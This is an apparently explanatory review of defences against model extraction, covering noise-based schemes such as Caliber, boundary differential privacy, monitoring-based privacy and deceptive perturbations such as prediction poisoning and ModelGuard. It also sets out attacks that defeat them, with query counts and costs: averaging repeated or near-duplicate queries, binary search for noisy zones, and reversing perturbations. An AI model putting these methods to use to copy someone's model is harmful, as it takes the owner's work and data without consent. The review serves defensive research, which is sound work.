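For a classifier with two labels and v = 1, a patient with the median margin still gets the model's usual label 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve in every model they tested. A provider can fit this curve to a model and then calculate the noise that produces a target accuracy. Across 25 combinations of image model and dataset, the resulting accuracy differed from the target by 1.1% on average.

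If each answer carries noise of intensity v, an attacker who repeats a query M times and averages the scores reduces the intensity to v/M. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the M answers has a smaller worst-case error. An attacker who can tolerate an intensity of v_use therefore needs at least v/v_use queries per input, which is 16 when v = 1 and v_use = 1/16.

They then tested how this affects a copy. The target was an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-100's training images. The attacker queried it once with each of the 25,000 images in the other half and trained three different networks on the scores. The columns show how much of its original accuracy the target kept.

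| Accuracy on test images | No noise | 95% kept | 85% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the target | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-56 copy | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-110 copy (same design as the target) | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| VGG-16 copy | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The noise made the copies less accurate, but at the strongest setting all three were more accurate than the noisy answers they were trained on. The copies lost 9 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 17 for the answers, because training on many different images averages out part of the noise.

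Repeating queries recovered most of the remaining lost accuracy. In a separate run at the strongest noise setting, the copy's accuracy rose from 50.0% with one query per image to 56.9% with four and 60.4% with sixteen, compared with 60.5% when the target added no noise. Sixteen queries per image is 400,000 in total, which would cost $40 at the $0.0001 per query that Chandrasekaran and colleagues assumed, compared with $2.50 for one query per image.

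The noise took many more queries to remove when the provider returned only labels. When the provider added noise internally and returned just the top label, the attacker needed 64 queries per image to reach 56.0%, slightly below the result from four queries per image with scores.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter language model that returned scores for the possible answers to multiple-choice questions. The attacker used its scores on 12,042 questions to improve three smaller models. Without noise, their accuracy rose by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 points. At the strongest noise setting, the smallest model still gained 2.3 points, while the other two ended up slightly worse than before. These differences are small for a test of 2,000 questions, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single figure.

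### Noise that stays the same

The provider can defeat simple repetition by generating the noise from the input, so that the same query always gets the same answer. In Wang and colleagues' test, this persistent noise kept the copy's accuracy at 50.3% even when the attacker sent every image sixteen times. The drawback is that honest customers can't remove the noise by repetition either, so if it reverses the prediction for Anna, her clinic gets the same wrong answer however often it asks.

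Attackers can get around persistent noise with near-duplicate queries. Changing a patient's age from 61 to 61.01 hardly affects the hospital's prediction, but it produces new noise, so the attacker can average the answers for many slightly different versions of one patient. The hospital could round the age before generating the noise, but the attacker could then make a slightly larger change or alter another feature. For text, Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could paraphrase the question.

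Parity functions have no useful near-duplicates, because changing any feature in the secret set reverses the answer. An attacker can use this to test a feature by querying many pairs of patients who differ only in that feature. The true answers differ in every pair if the feature is in the set, and match in every pair if it isn't. With 40% of labels flipped, a comparison is wrong 48% of the time, so this attack takes many more queries than plain repetition. But every query is different, so persistent noise doesn't prevent it.

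The attacker may not need near-duplicates. Suppose the hospital uses logistic regression with 50 features coded as +1 or −1, and adds persistent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds. An attacker queries 10,000 random patients once each and fits a linear model to the answers by least squares. Each estimated weight will typically be off by about 0.01, and the copy's log-odds for a new patient by about 0.07. If the noise were redrawn for each query, an attacker averaging repeated answers would need 196 queries to reach that precision for a single patient. The fitted model reaches it for every possible patient with 10,000 queries in total, because every answer helps to estimate the same 50 weights and intercept.

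For this reason, Wang and colleagues say that their lower bound covers only recovering the scores for one input, not extraction as a whole. How many queries an attacker needs to make a good copy of a model protected by Caliber remains an open question. The sixteen-fold increase comes from one way of training a copy on one dataset, and an attacker with a better method might need fewer queries. Wang and colleagues describe Caliber as a way to make copying harder, and recommend using it with limits on the number of queries.

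### Attackers who adapt

Very small changes to the answers are attractive because customers hardly notice them. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, tested two of these, rounding outputs to four decimal places and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Their target was a feed-forward block, one of the repeated components of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The attack finds the directions of the block's hidden weights by measuring how sharply its outputs curve. Along a single direction, it estimates the curvature from three queries spaced a distance h apart:

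(f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)) / h²

Dividing by h² magnifies any error in the outputs. Rounding to four decimals can change each output by up to 0.00005 and the numerator by up to 0.0002. With h = 0.01, the error in the curvature can be as large as 2, enough to hide the true value. With h = 0.3, it is at most about 0.002. A larger step makes the formula itself less accurate, but here the loss of accuracy was small.

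At h = 0.01, rounding and noise each reduced the average alignment between the recovered and true weight directions from 0.92 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. At h = 0.3, alignment returned to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise. The attacker can choose h without knowing the true weights by checking which value gives the most consistent measurements. Each value takes 8,193 queries, so trying all five that the researchers tested would take about 41,000.

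This attack requires exact numerical access to a block inside the model, which ordinary customers don't have. The researchers tested the two defences on only one model, and they don't claim that stronger noise would fail. But their results show that testing a defence against an attacker who never changes tactics can be misleading.

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński et al., 2025) tested a larger disturbance, flipping 10% of the labels, against an attacker with a very small query budget. Graph neural networks classify linked items, such as researchers who have written papers together. The attacker sorts unlabelled items into 100 clusters, queries the model for the label of the item nearest each cluster's centre, and trains a small classifier on the 100 labels.

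The attack did not correct for the flipped labels, yet the copies' accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points across five datasets. Fidelity fell by between 8 and 12 points on four of them, perhaps partly because of how the researchers measured it. If 10% of the answers had been flipped, even a perfect copy of the original model would match only 90% of them. Flipping mattered more when the attacker had only ten queries, because one wrong label was then a tenth of the training data. On Pubmed, a network of medical papers, the copy's accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, although results varied by six or seven points between runs.

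On a network of physics researchers, the original model was 96.0% accurate, so flipping 10% of its labels would reduce the accuracy of the answers customers receive to about 86%. A copy trained on 100 of those noisy answers was 90.0% accurate.

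## Can a guarantee like differential privacy be written for the model itself?

DP makes two neighbouring datasets hard to tell apart. A similar guarantee for a model needs something to take the place of those datasets. Researchers have tried pairs of queries, classes of functions, and the populations that training records come from. None of the resulting guarantees rules out every method by which an attacker with enough queries could build a copy about as good as the paid service.

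### Hiding the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it labels "yes" from those it labels "no". Many label-only attacks send most of their queries close to the boundary, where each answer reveals the most about its position. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes adding noise only there. The model's owner chooses a distance Δ, and inputs closer than Δ to the boundary form a sensitive zone. Suppose the hospital's model predicts that patients will return if one test result is above 620. If Δ is 10, the zone runs from 610 to 630. A query about a patient with a result of 625 gets a randomised answer, while a query about a patient with 700 gets the model's true answer.

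The guarantee, called ε-boundary differential privacy, concerns any two queries in the zone. Write y₁ and y₂ for the model's true labels and A(y₁) and A(y₂) for the labels it returns. The definition requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / P[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

The two queries take the place of neighbouring datasets. If ε is small, someone who sees both answers can hardly tell whether the queries lie on the same side of the boundary.

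To achieve this, boundary randomised response keeps the true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and returns the other label otherwise. At ε = ln 3, e^ε is 3 and p is 1/2 + √8/8, or 0.854. Ordinary randomised response at the same ε keeps the true label with probability only 0.75.

The two methods differ because their ε values measure different things. Ordinary randomised response limits what one answer reveals about one label. Each answer is right with probability 0.75 and wrong with probability 0.25, a ratio of 3 to 1, so ε is ln 3, or 1.10. The boundary version limits what two answers reveal about whether two labels match. At p = 0.854, the chance that both answers are right or both are wrong is 0.854² + 0.146², which is 0.75. If the two answers match, the odds are therefore 3 to 1 that the true labels match too. An error in either answer can make the comparison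 wrong, so each answer can be more accurate than the comparison. Measured in the ordinary way, each answer has an ε of ln(0.854/0.146), or 1.76, instead of 1.10.

| Stated ε | True label kept, ordinary version | True label kept, boundary version | Ordinary ε of the boundary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| 0.64 | 65.5% | 77.8% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 84.0% | 1.66 |
| ln 3 (1.10) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 1.76 |

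The proof also assumes that, before seeing any answers, the attacker considers "yes" and "no" equally likely for each query and treats the two answers as independent. Independence is unrealistic for two nearly identical queries, which almost certainly have the same label.

A neural network's boundary has no simple formula, so the owner needs another way to check whether a query is in the zone. Zheng and colleagues shift one feature of the query at a time, by +Δ and by −Δ, and check whether the model's label changes. With 50 features, this takes up to 100 extra predictions. If any of these "corner points" has a different label, the boundary crosses the line between that point and the query, so the query is less than Δ from the boundary.

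The converse holds if the owner measures distance by adding up the changes in all the features and the boundary is nearly flat over such a short distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the test can miss sensitive queries. For example, if a linear model has 50 equally important features, changing one of them by Δ moves the query only about Δ/7 closer to the boundary.

Finally, the system caches each noisy answer, which makes the noise persistent.

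### How well it worked

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on data on edible and poisonous mushrooms and on census records labelled by income. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, with every feature scaled to the range −1 to 1. The attack searched along lines between inputs answered "yes" and inputs answered "no" for points near the boundary, then trained a copy of the model on the answers.

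With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the defence lowered the copies' fidelity on sensitive inputs by up to 12 percentage points, although the benefit appeared only after about 5,000 queries. For three of the four models, more than 80% of answers were still the model's true labels after 20,000 queries. Concentrating the noise near the boundary reduced fidelity on sensitive inputs by 5 to 7 points more than flipping labels everywhere at a rate that gave the copies about the same overall fidelity.

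The width of the zone, Δ, affected the quality of the attacker's copy much more than ε, the number in the formal guarantee, did. Widening Δ from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced fidelity by up to 12 points. Lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01 reduced it by at most 4, even though that change more than doubles the share of flipped labels in the zone, from 22% to 46%.

A longer paper, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, extended the method to models with more than two classes. When a query is near a boundary, the system takes a vote among the corner points whose labels changed to identify the class on the other side. It then returns either the true class or the one identified by the vote, with the same probabilities as before.

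The extended method protected image classifiers less. The researchers attacked two of them, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, by sending photographs from a public collection. Fidelity fell by only 1.5 points when the attacker chose photographs at random, since few of them were near a boundary. It fell by 4 points for digits and 2.7 for CIFAR-10 when the attacker looked for photographs near one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the corner-point test may be unreliable for inputs with thousands of values.

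### Does the boundary stay hidden?

Zheng and colleagues claim that an attacker can't locate the boundary more precisely than the zone, no matter how many queries they send. They reason that the guarantee holds for any two queries in the zone, so choosing queries carefully doesn't help. They also found that fidelity levelled off as the number of queries grew, and took this as evidence of a theoretical upper limit.

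Even if the claim were true, the attacker could still get a good copy of the model. True answers outside the zone show that the hospital's cutoff lies somewhere between 610 and 630. Suppose 5% of patients fall in the zone, spread evenly. A copy with its cutoff anywhere in the zone disagrees with the model on at most 2.5% of all patients. At ε = 0.01, the hospital's own service gives the wrong label to 46.5% of patients in the zone, or 2.3% of all patients.

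But the claim does not follow from the definition, which limits only what an attacker learns from two answers. The cache stops exact repeats but not near-duplicate queries. At ε = ln 3, an attacker who compares one answer from each of two places in the zone can tell with 75% accuracy whether their labels match. Sending 11 nearly identical queries at each place and comparing the two majorities raises the accuracy to 99.5%. At ε = 0.01, the attacker needs about 1,080 queries in one place for a majority that is right 99% of the time. That is a lot of queries, but the number is finite, and the attacker can repeat the process ever closer to the boundary.

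Another attack needs fewer queries and uses the noise to find the zone. The attacker sends 20 different queries whose test results all lie within 0.01 of each other. Below 610, all the answers are "no". Inside the zone, the answers are almost certain to be mixed, since even at ε = 0.01 the chance of 20 identical answers is less than one in 100,000. By halving the range 14 times, the attacker can find the lower edge of the zone to within 0.1 using 280 queries, and the upper edge using 280 more. The cutoff is halfway between them. This works even at ε = 0, when every answer in the zone is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

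For a linear model with many features, the edges of the zone are parallel to the boundary, so an attacker who copies one edge gets the right weights and only has to correct the intercept. The attack requires inputs that can vary finely, so it would be harder against a model that accepted only a few fixed values for each feature.

The longer paper includes a variant in which the noise fades gradually with distance from the boundary, so the noisy zone has no sharp edge. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.16, as in the paper's main test, a query right at the boundary gets a random label. A query at distance Δ gets the true label 64% of the time, and one at a distance of 2, the full range of a feature, gets it 96% of the time. The attacker can no longer look for the edge of the zone, but most labels on each side of the boundary are still true. At a hundredth of Δ from the boundary, the majority label from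 about 6,800 nearby queries is right 99% of the time. Halving that distance doubles the number of queries needed. The drawback of this variant is that even patients far from the boundary sometimes get a wrong answer.

*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) also examines the claimed limit, comparing the share of true labels that customers receive with the fidelity of the copy. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the two converge at around 80% as the number of queries grows, and Xian and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why.

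Suppose 40% of queries fall in the zone and are answered by coin toss, so customers receive the true label 80% of the time. The theorem assumes that the owner could have used another model that gives the opposite label everywhere in the zone and the same label everywhere else. Both models fit the noisy answers equally well. An attacker who has to pick one at random gets a fidelity of either 100% or 60%, for an average of 80%.

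This supports a limit only under restrictive conditions. The answers are coin tosses only at ε = 0. At ε = 0.01, the true model fits the answers slightly better than the opposite model does, and an attacker with enough queries can detect the difference. The opposite model may also not exist. The opposite of the hospital's model would have to answer "yes" from 610 to 620 and "no" from 620 to 630. No single cutoff can do that, so an attacker who knows that the model uses a cutoff can rule out the opposite model. Zheng and colleagues plotted the copies' fidelity on sensitive inputs, so the copies' fidelity across all inputs was probably higher than 80%.

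### Adding noise as the copy improves

Two papers from 2020 describe attacks on boundary differential privacy that repeat queries. In *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) sent each query many times and used the averaged answers in the equation-solving attack on linear and logistic regression. Against logistic regressions protected by boundary differential privacy, the copies agreed with the originals on 61% to 67% of inputs after 1,000 queries and 88% after 20,000.

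This result seems to depend on leaving out the cache, which would return the same answer whenever a query is repeated exactly. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) also reports that the boundary method fails against a later extraction attack when it has no cache.

Li and colleagues proposed varying the amount of noise unpredictably between groups of queries. On its own, this doesn't prevent an attacker from averaging the noise away. If the errors are independent, centred on zero and limited in size, they still cancel out when averaged, even if some are larger than others.

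In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) made the noise depend on how much the attacker seems to have learned. They also improved the attack so that it starts with two copies of each query and doubles the number until the average answer is precise enough.

Their defence has a monitor that estimates how much of the training data's information each query and answer gives away. It measures how strongly they correlate with the training records and subtracts the overlap with earlier queries. The system then sets the ε of the next answer to

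ε_i = √(p·(L_t − L_i))

where L_i is the estimated leakage so far, L_t is the most the owner will tolerate, and p is a constant chosen to fit the total privacy budget. In the paper's example, L_t is 10 and p is 0.1. The first answer gets an ε of 1. After 5 units of leakage, ε has fallen to 0.71, and after 9 units to 0.32. At 10 units it is zero, so an answer with two possible labels becomes a coin toss.

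In experiments on four datasets, the improved attack produced copies that were more than 80% faithful to models protected by boundary differential privacy at ε = 1, almost as good as copies of unprotected models. The monitoring-based defence kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%. The monitor also tracked the attack's progress better than an earlier warning system. For a spam filter with 46 features, sending each query 17 times produced a copy that was 70% faithful. The monitor estimated 61%, and the earlier system estimated 29%.

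The method protects the model by making answers useless once a user has asked too much, much like a query limit. A clinic that sends many genuine queries could reach the same threshold. Yan and colleagues say that their method slows the attack but does not eliminate it, and they leave collusion between users largely to future work.

The monitor controls the ε of whatever method adds the noise. That method may compare two training sets or two queries near the boundary, and the monitor adds no new equivalent of neighbouring datasets. Its leakage estimate isn't a DP guarantee, because it is based on correlations and doesn't limit what an attacker could infer. Adjusting the noise may even weaken the protection of the records, because the amount depends on how closely a query resembles real patients. An attacker who can estimate the noise level might therefore learn something about who is in the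 training data.

### Measuring how badly the best copy must do

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) presents a framework in which a model's owner asks how large a copy's error must be, rather than whether two things are hard to tell apart.

The owner has a function f* and answers each query X_i with f*(X_i) + e_i, where e_i is the disturbance. The attacker sends n queries and uses the answers to build a copy. The framework defines two main quantities, usually as squared errors:

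- The utility loss U is the average error in the answers that customers receive.
- The privacy level is the expected error of the copy when the attacker uses the best available method and f* is the hardest function in a given class to copy.

The framework ranks defences with the same utility loss by their privacy level, where higher is better. It also compares the effort of copying the model with the effort of collecting real data. To learn a linear function from noisy real-world data, the attacker needs about twice as many records to halve the squared error. If the owner gives exact answers, the attacker can copy the function perfectly with a fixed number of queries. The ratio of records to queries therefore grows without limit as the required precision increases.

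The class of functions takes the place of neighbouring datasets, since the attacker has to work out which function in the class produces the answers. But the privacy level is a weaker guarantee than DP, which holds for every possible dataset, including the hospital's. A high privacy level means that, for every attack considered, some function in the class is hard to copy, though the hospital's own model may still be easy to copy.

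The main theorems show how quickly the copy's error can fall for functions that don't change too abruptly. They assume the attacker chooses queries at random, without adapting them to earlier answers. With d features and n queries, the error falls in proportion to n^(−2/d) if the owner adds no noise, and n^(−2/(d+2)) if the owner adds independent noise of a fixed size. With ten features, halving the error takes 32 times as many queries without noise and 64 times as many with it. Independent noise slows the attacker, but the error still falls towards zero. Another theorem shows that, against this kind of noise, no other way of choosing queries gives a faster rate.

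These rates apply to a very broad class of functions. If the attacker knows that the hospital uses logistic regression, and the noise is added to the log-odds, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. The theorems also leave out constant factors, so the hospital can't use them to work out how many queries an attacker would need.

Dependent noise works better because its errors cancel more slowly. Suppose the correlation between the errors in two answers falls as k^(−γ), where k is how many queries apart they are and γ is between 0 and 1. Averaging 1,000 answers leaves roughly half the variance of the errors if γ = 0.1, compared with a thousandth if the errors are independent. The theorem for this case adds a term proportional to U·n^(−γ) to the copy's error, and halving that term at γ = 0.1 takes about 1,000 times as many queries.

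How well this works depends on the order in which the owner can assign the noise. If all the queries arrive together, the owner can sort them and give similar inputs similar errors. If the attacker waits for each answer before sending the next query, the owner can only correlate the errors in order of arrival, and the attacker may learn faster.

The extreme case is to add the same constant to every answer. Wang, Yang and Ding prove that this achieves the best possible rate for a given utility loss U against an attacker who predicts each answer from the nearest recorded ones. The copy's error stays around U however many queries the attacker sends.

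This protects the model less than it seems to. If the hospital adds 0.1 to every risk score, the copy's scores will also be 0.1 too high, so the copy will be as accurate as the service. It will also rank patients in the same order as the unaltered scores. A rival clinic that knows how many of its own patients returned could notice that the scores are too high on average and subtract the difference. The theorem does not cover an attacker with such outside information.

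Wang, Yang and Ding tailor the errors to the attacker's method to make the copy worse than the service. One defence targets an attacker who fits polynomials and chooses their degree automatically. It adds errors that resemble a higher-degree polynomial, so the attacker fits an overcomplicated curve. In theory, the ratio of the copy's error to the customers' error can grow without limit. In a simulation with a quadratic function, 20 queries gave a perfect copy when there was no defence. This defence was the only one of five options that made the copy's error larger than the customers' error.

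Another experiment tested a language model that detects hate speech, trained on about 160,000 labelled comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 85% accuracy. At one cent per query, the copy cost $10, while labelling the original data at one cent per comment would have cost more than $1,000. Randomly shuffling the class probabilities in some answers, a form of independent noise, barely hindered the attacker.

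A dependent disturbance was much more effective. The owner found the most common class among the attacker's queries and increased its score by the same amount in every answer. The copies then put almost every comment in that class. With two classes, however, this defence adds a constant to the log-odds, so an attacker with some correctly labelled comments could estimate the shift and remove it, as with adding 0.1 to every risk score.

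### Hiding facts about the whole dataset

Since DP hides one record and a model reflects thousands, it might seem natural to hide properties of the whole dataset instead. Distribution privacy does this by comparing populations. Suppose the hospital wants to conceal whether 20% or 30% of its patients smoke. Write P₁ and P₂ for the two populations from which its records might have come. The guarantee requires, in both directions,

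P[A(D) ∈ S | D drawn from P₁] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D) ∈ S | D drawn from P₂] + δ

The two populations take the place of neighbouring datasets. Attribute privacy is a related guarantee for a sensitive column of the data. It can protect either a summary of the actual records, such as the share of smokers among the hospital's 10,000 patients, or the underlying rate, such as the smoking rate in the population.

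Hiding such a property can take far more noise than hiding a person. The number of smokers would be about 2,000 in one case and 3,000 in the other. To hide the difference at ε = 1, the hospital would have to add Laplace noise with a scale of about 1,000 to the published count, compared with a scale of 1 to hide one patient.

For a model, it may be easier to fix the proportion of smokers in the training data. The hospital could train on 1,500 randomly chosen smokers and 6,000 randomly chosen non-smokers, whichever of the two populations it has. If the populations differ only in their share of smokers, the model then reveals almost nothing about that share. The model can still learn how test results predict a return to hospital, and an attacker can still copy it.

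The hospital could instead choose two populations that differ in the function itself. A high test result would make patients more likely to return in one population and less likely in the other. A strong guarantee for this pair would hide the function, but only by preventing the model from learning it. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a training method that worked equally well for both populations could get the direction of the effect right at most 73% of the time, the same limit as for group privacy across the whole dataset.

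"Attribute privacy" can also mean protecting the person described in a query. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who sees a patient's prediction, knows most of the patient's details and wants to infer a missing one, such as weight. Here the neighbours are inputs within a distance R of each other. The system classifies many noisy versions of the input and returns the most common label. If it can certify that every input within R of the original would get the same label, that label gives almost no help in telling those inputs apart.

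One attack reconstructs typical faces from a face classifier's training data. In one test, the method reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%. But Jin and colleagues found that the method doesn't prevent someone from copying the model's function by training on its answers.

No guarantee of this kind could hold for every input of a useful classifier. If every input had the same label as all others within R, a chain of inputs less than R apart could connect any two patients without the label changing, so the model would give every patient the same answer. A classifier that gives different answers must have a boundary where the certified distance shrinks to zero, and an attacker can search for that boundary.

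*CREDIT* (2026) uses noise to help a model's owner identify copies. It adds Gaussian noise to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents each input. This puts an upper limit on the mutual information between the protected model's embeddings and another model's. The method uses this mutual information to judge whether a suspect model is a copy, because an independently trained model usually shares little information with the original, while a copy shares much more. The guarantee therefore applies to the evidence of copying and does not prevent someone from copying the model's function by querying it.

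## Do perturbations designed to mislead the copy work better than random noise?

Designed perturbations usually harm the copy more than random noise does when the attacker trains on the answers as they arrive. Much of that advantage disappears if the attacker knows about the defence and reverses it, or discards the scores and keeps only the top label.

### Errors that more queries don't remove

Variance is the part of an error that changes from one answer to the next, and bias is the part that remains after averaging. Suppose the hospital's model gives a score that rises by 1.20 per unit of age. If the hospital adds noise centred on zero, an attacker might estimate 1.35 from a few queries and 1.21 from many. If it instead returns scores that rise by 1.50 per unit, the attacker will estimate 1.50 however many queries they send.

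Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, creates a bias of this kind by altering each input before the model processes it. For a linear model with intercept α and slope β, the service replaces an input x with x + γ(x + λz), where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and γ and λ are secret constants. The score becomes

α + (1 + γ)βx + γβλz

The last term is ordinary noise, which averages out. The attacker's estimate of the slope converges to (1 + γ)β, which is 1.50 if β = 1.20 and γ = 0.25.

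Customers receive the same bias as the attacker. If the inputs average zero, the mean squared error in customers' scores is (βγ)²(Var(x) + λ²), so the hospital can't increase the attacker's error without increasing theirs. A copy with a slope of 1.50 also matches the service on average. Grana accepts this because the method aims to hide the original parameters, which can be valuable in themselves. An attacker who learns λ may still be able to recover them. With λ = 0.5, the scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of βγλ = 0.15. Dividing by λ gives 0.30, and subtracting that from 1.50 gives the original slope of 1.20.

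A thief who only wants a working model does not need this correction. The copy will be worse than the service only if the errors harm someone training on thousands of answers more than they harm a clinic reading a single answer.

### Misleading the training

Early designs tried to do this for image classifiers. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, distort the scores while aiming to keep the top label. With two labels, their "reverse sigmoid" turns a score y into

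ŷ = y − b·(s(g·ln(y/(1 − y))) − 1/2)

where s is the S-shaped function that converts log-odds to a probability, b sets the size of the change and g its shape. With b = 0.6 and g = 0.2, a score of 0.83 becomes 0.78, and so does a score of 0.9999. An attacker who receives 0.78 can't tell a fairly confident "yes" from a nearly certain one.

Lee and colleagues compared the reverse sigmoid with random noise that left the order of the classes unchanged. After 19,200 queries, the reverse sigmoid led to less faithful copies on all six datasets, for example 68% against 87% on MNIST and 40% against 46% on CIFAR-10. They did not make the two perturbations the same size, so the comparison is rough.

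Attackers who knew the defence had mixed results on CIFAR-10. Building the same formula into the copy gave a fidelity of 10%, and training a small network to reverse the formula gave 22%. But using only the top labels gave 78%, close to the 82% from unaltered scores. The defence therefore mainly increased the number of queries needed to reach 78%, from 4,800 with true scores to 19,200 with labels. The difference was larger on MNIST, where 300 images with scores produced a slightly better copy than 19,200 with labels.

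*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) targets the gradient that training uses to adjust the copy's weights. With two labels, the size and sign of each adjustment depend on the answer minus the copy's current prediction. Suppose the copy predicts 0.60 for a patient and the hospital's true score is 0.83. Training on 0.83 would raise the copy's prediction, but if the hospital returns 0.55, training lowers it, even though 0.55 still means "yes".

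With more classes, the gradient can point in many more directions, and the defence searches for the answer that turns it furthest from its true direction. The provider can't see the attacker's copy, so it calculates gradients on a stand-in network. An untrained network with random weights worked best. For each query, the defence tests answers that put all the probability on a single class, picks the one that turns the gradient most, and mixes as much of it into the true answer as a preset limit allows. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced this rule of thumb with a provably optimal algorithm.

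Prediction poisoning reduced the accuracy of copies by 30–53% on MNIST and 13–28% on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, while lowering the service's own accuracy by 1–2%. Orekondy and colleagues report that it could match the effect of other defences, including random noise, with much smaller changes to the answers.

Both methods alter the answers to every customer. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, change only the answers to unusual inputs. Thieves often lack suitable data, so they might query a classifier of dog breeds with photographs of cats. Classifiers tend to be less confident about such inputs. The provider therefore trains a second model to give wrong answers, and blends it with the real one. The wrong answer's share of the blend is

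1 / (1 + e^(1000(m − τ)))

where m is the real model's highest probability and τ is a threshold. With τ at 0.70, a query with m = 0.71 gets an answer that is 99.995% real, and a query with m = 0.69 gets one that is 99.995% wrong.

On a set of flower photographs, this method held the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning, when both services were about 91% accurate. The attackers in these tests sent unrelated or artificially altered photographs, but a rival clinic that sends its own patients' details would look like any other customer. Honest clinics would also get deliberately false answers about the patients whose outcomes are hardest for the model to predict.

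### Reversing the perturbation

Each of these defences follows a rule, and an attacker who knows the rule can try to work backwards to the true answer. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested the older designs against such attackers and proposed a replacement with two versions. Both versions keep the top label and limit the total change in the class probabilities.

ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker trains on the answers as received. If y_k is the true probability of class k and ŷ_k the one returned, it chooses the ŷ_k that make

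Σ ŷ_k·ln y_k

as small as possible within the limits. This moves probability towards the classes that the model considers least likely.

ModelGuard-S is designed for an attacker with the best possible recovery method. It returns the same answer for many different true answers, so that nobody can tell them apart. Suppose the hospital allows a total change of 0.2, which for two labels means moving a score by up to 0.1. The first "yes" has a score of 0.83, which the system stores and returns. A later score of 0.78 is within 0.1 of that, so that clinic also receives 0.83. A score of 0.95 is too far away, so the system stores it as a second answer.

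A score of 0.90 is now within reach of both stored answers. The system returns 0.83 because it was stored first, even though 0.95 is closer. If the system returned the closer answer, the result for a patient with a score of 0.90 would change from 0.83 to 0.95 once 0.95 was stored. An attacker who noticed the change would learn that the true score lies between the two.

Tang and colleagues left randomised defences out of their analysis because an attacker with unlimited queries can average repeated answers to remove the noise, leaving only the bias. They tried two main ways of recovering the true answers. In learned recovery, the attacker trains small models, applies the defence to their outputs, and trains a network to turn the perturbed outputs back into the originals. In lookup recovery, the attacker makes a table of possible true answers and their perturbed versions, then averages all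 the true answers that would have produced the perturbed answer received.

The table shows the accuracy of copies on CUB200 after 50,000 queries. The original model was 82.2% accurate.

| Defence | Scores as received | Learned recovery | Lookup recovery | Top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 49.1% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 61.4% | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% | 49.1% |
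| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% | 27.3% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% | 49.1% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% | 49.1% |

Lookup recovery removed all the protection from the three older defences and most of ModelGuard-W's. But the test favoured the attacker, because the researchers kept the table to a manageable size by filling it with answers close to each true answer, which a real attacker wouldn't know. That probably explains how the attack could appear to recover answers that adaptive misinformation had almost entirely replaced.

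Learned recovery had no such help and is a more realistic test. It undid about half the effect of prediction poisoning on CUB200 and most of the effect on Caltech256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object. On Caltech256, it raised the copy's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.2%, compared with 83.0% with no defence. It made the copy worse against either version of ModelGuard on CUB200.

An attacker who doesn't know how to reverse a defence can still ignore the scores and train the copy on the labels alone. Against ModelGuard-W, this raised the copy's accuracy from 32.1% to 49.1%. Adaptive misinformation resists this attack better because it also changes labels, which lowers the service's accuracy by about one percentage point.

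When there are few classes, the top label alone is enough to train a good copy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, copies reached 83.5% when trained on labels and 87.3% when trained on exact scores. A defence that leaves the top label intact can therefore do little to make the copy worse, and the best attack on ModelGuard-S reached 85.4%.

Returning only labels protected the CUB200 model slightly better than ModelGuard-S did. The best attack reached 53.3% against the label-only service and 55.6% against ModelGuard-S. But ModelGuard-S still gives customers scores they can use, for example to notice inputs unlike the training data.

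### Detecting an unknown defence

An attacker may not know which defence a provider uses. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) showed how to identify it when the target is an encoder. An encoder turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, which customers use to build their own classifiers.

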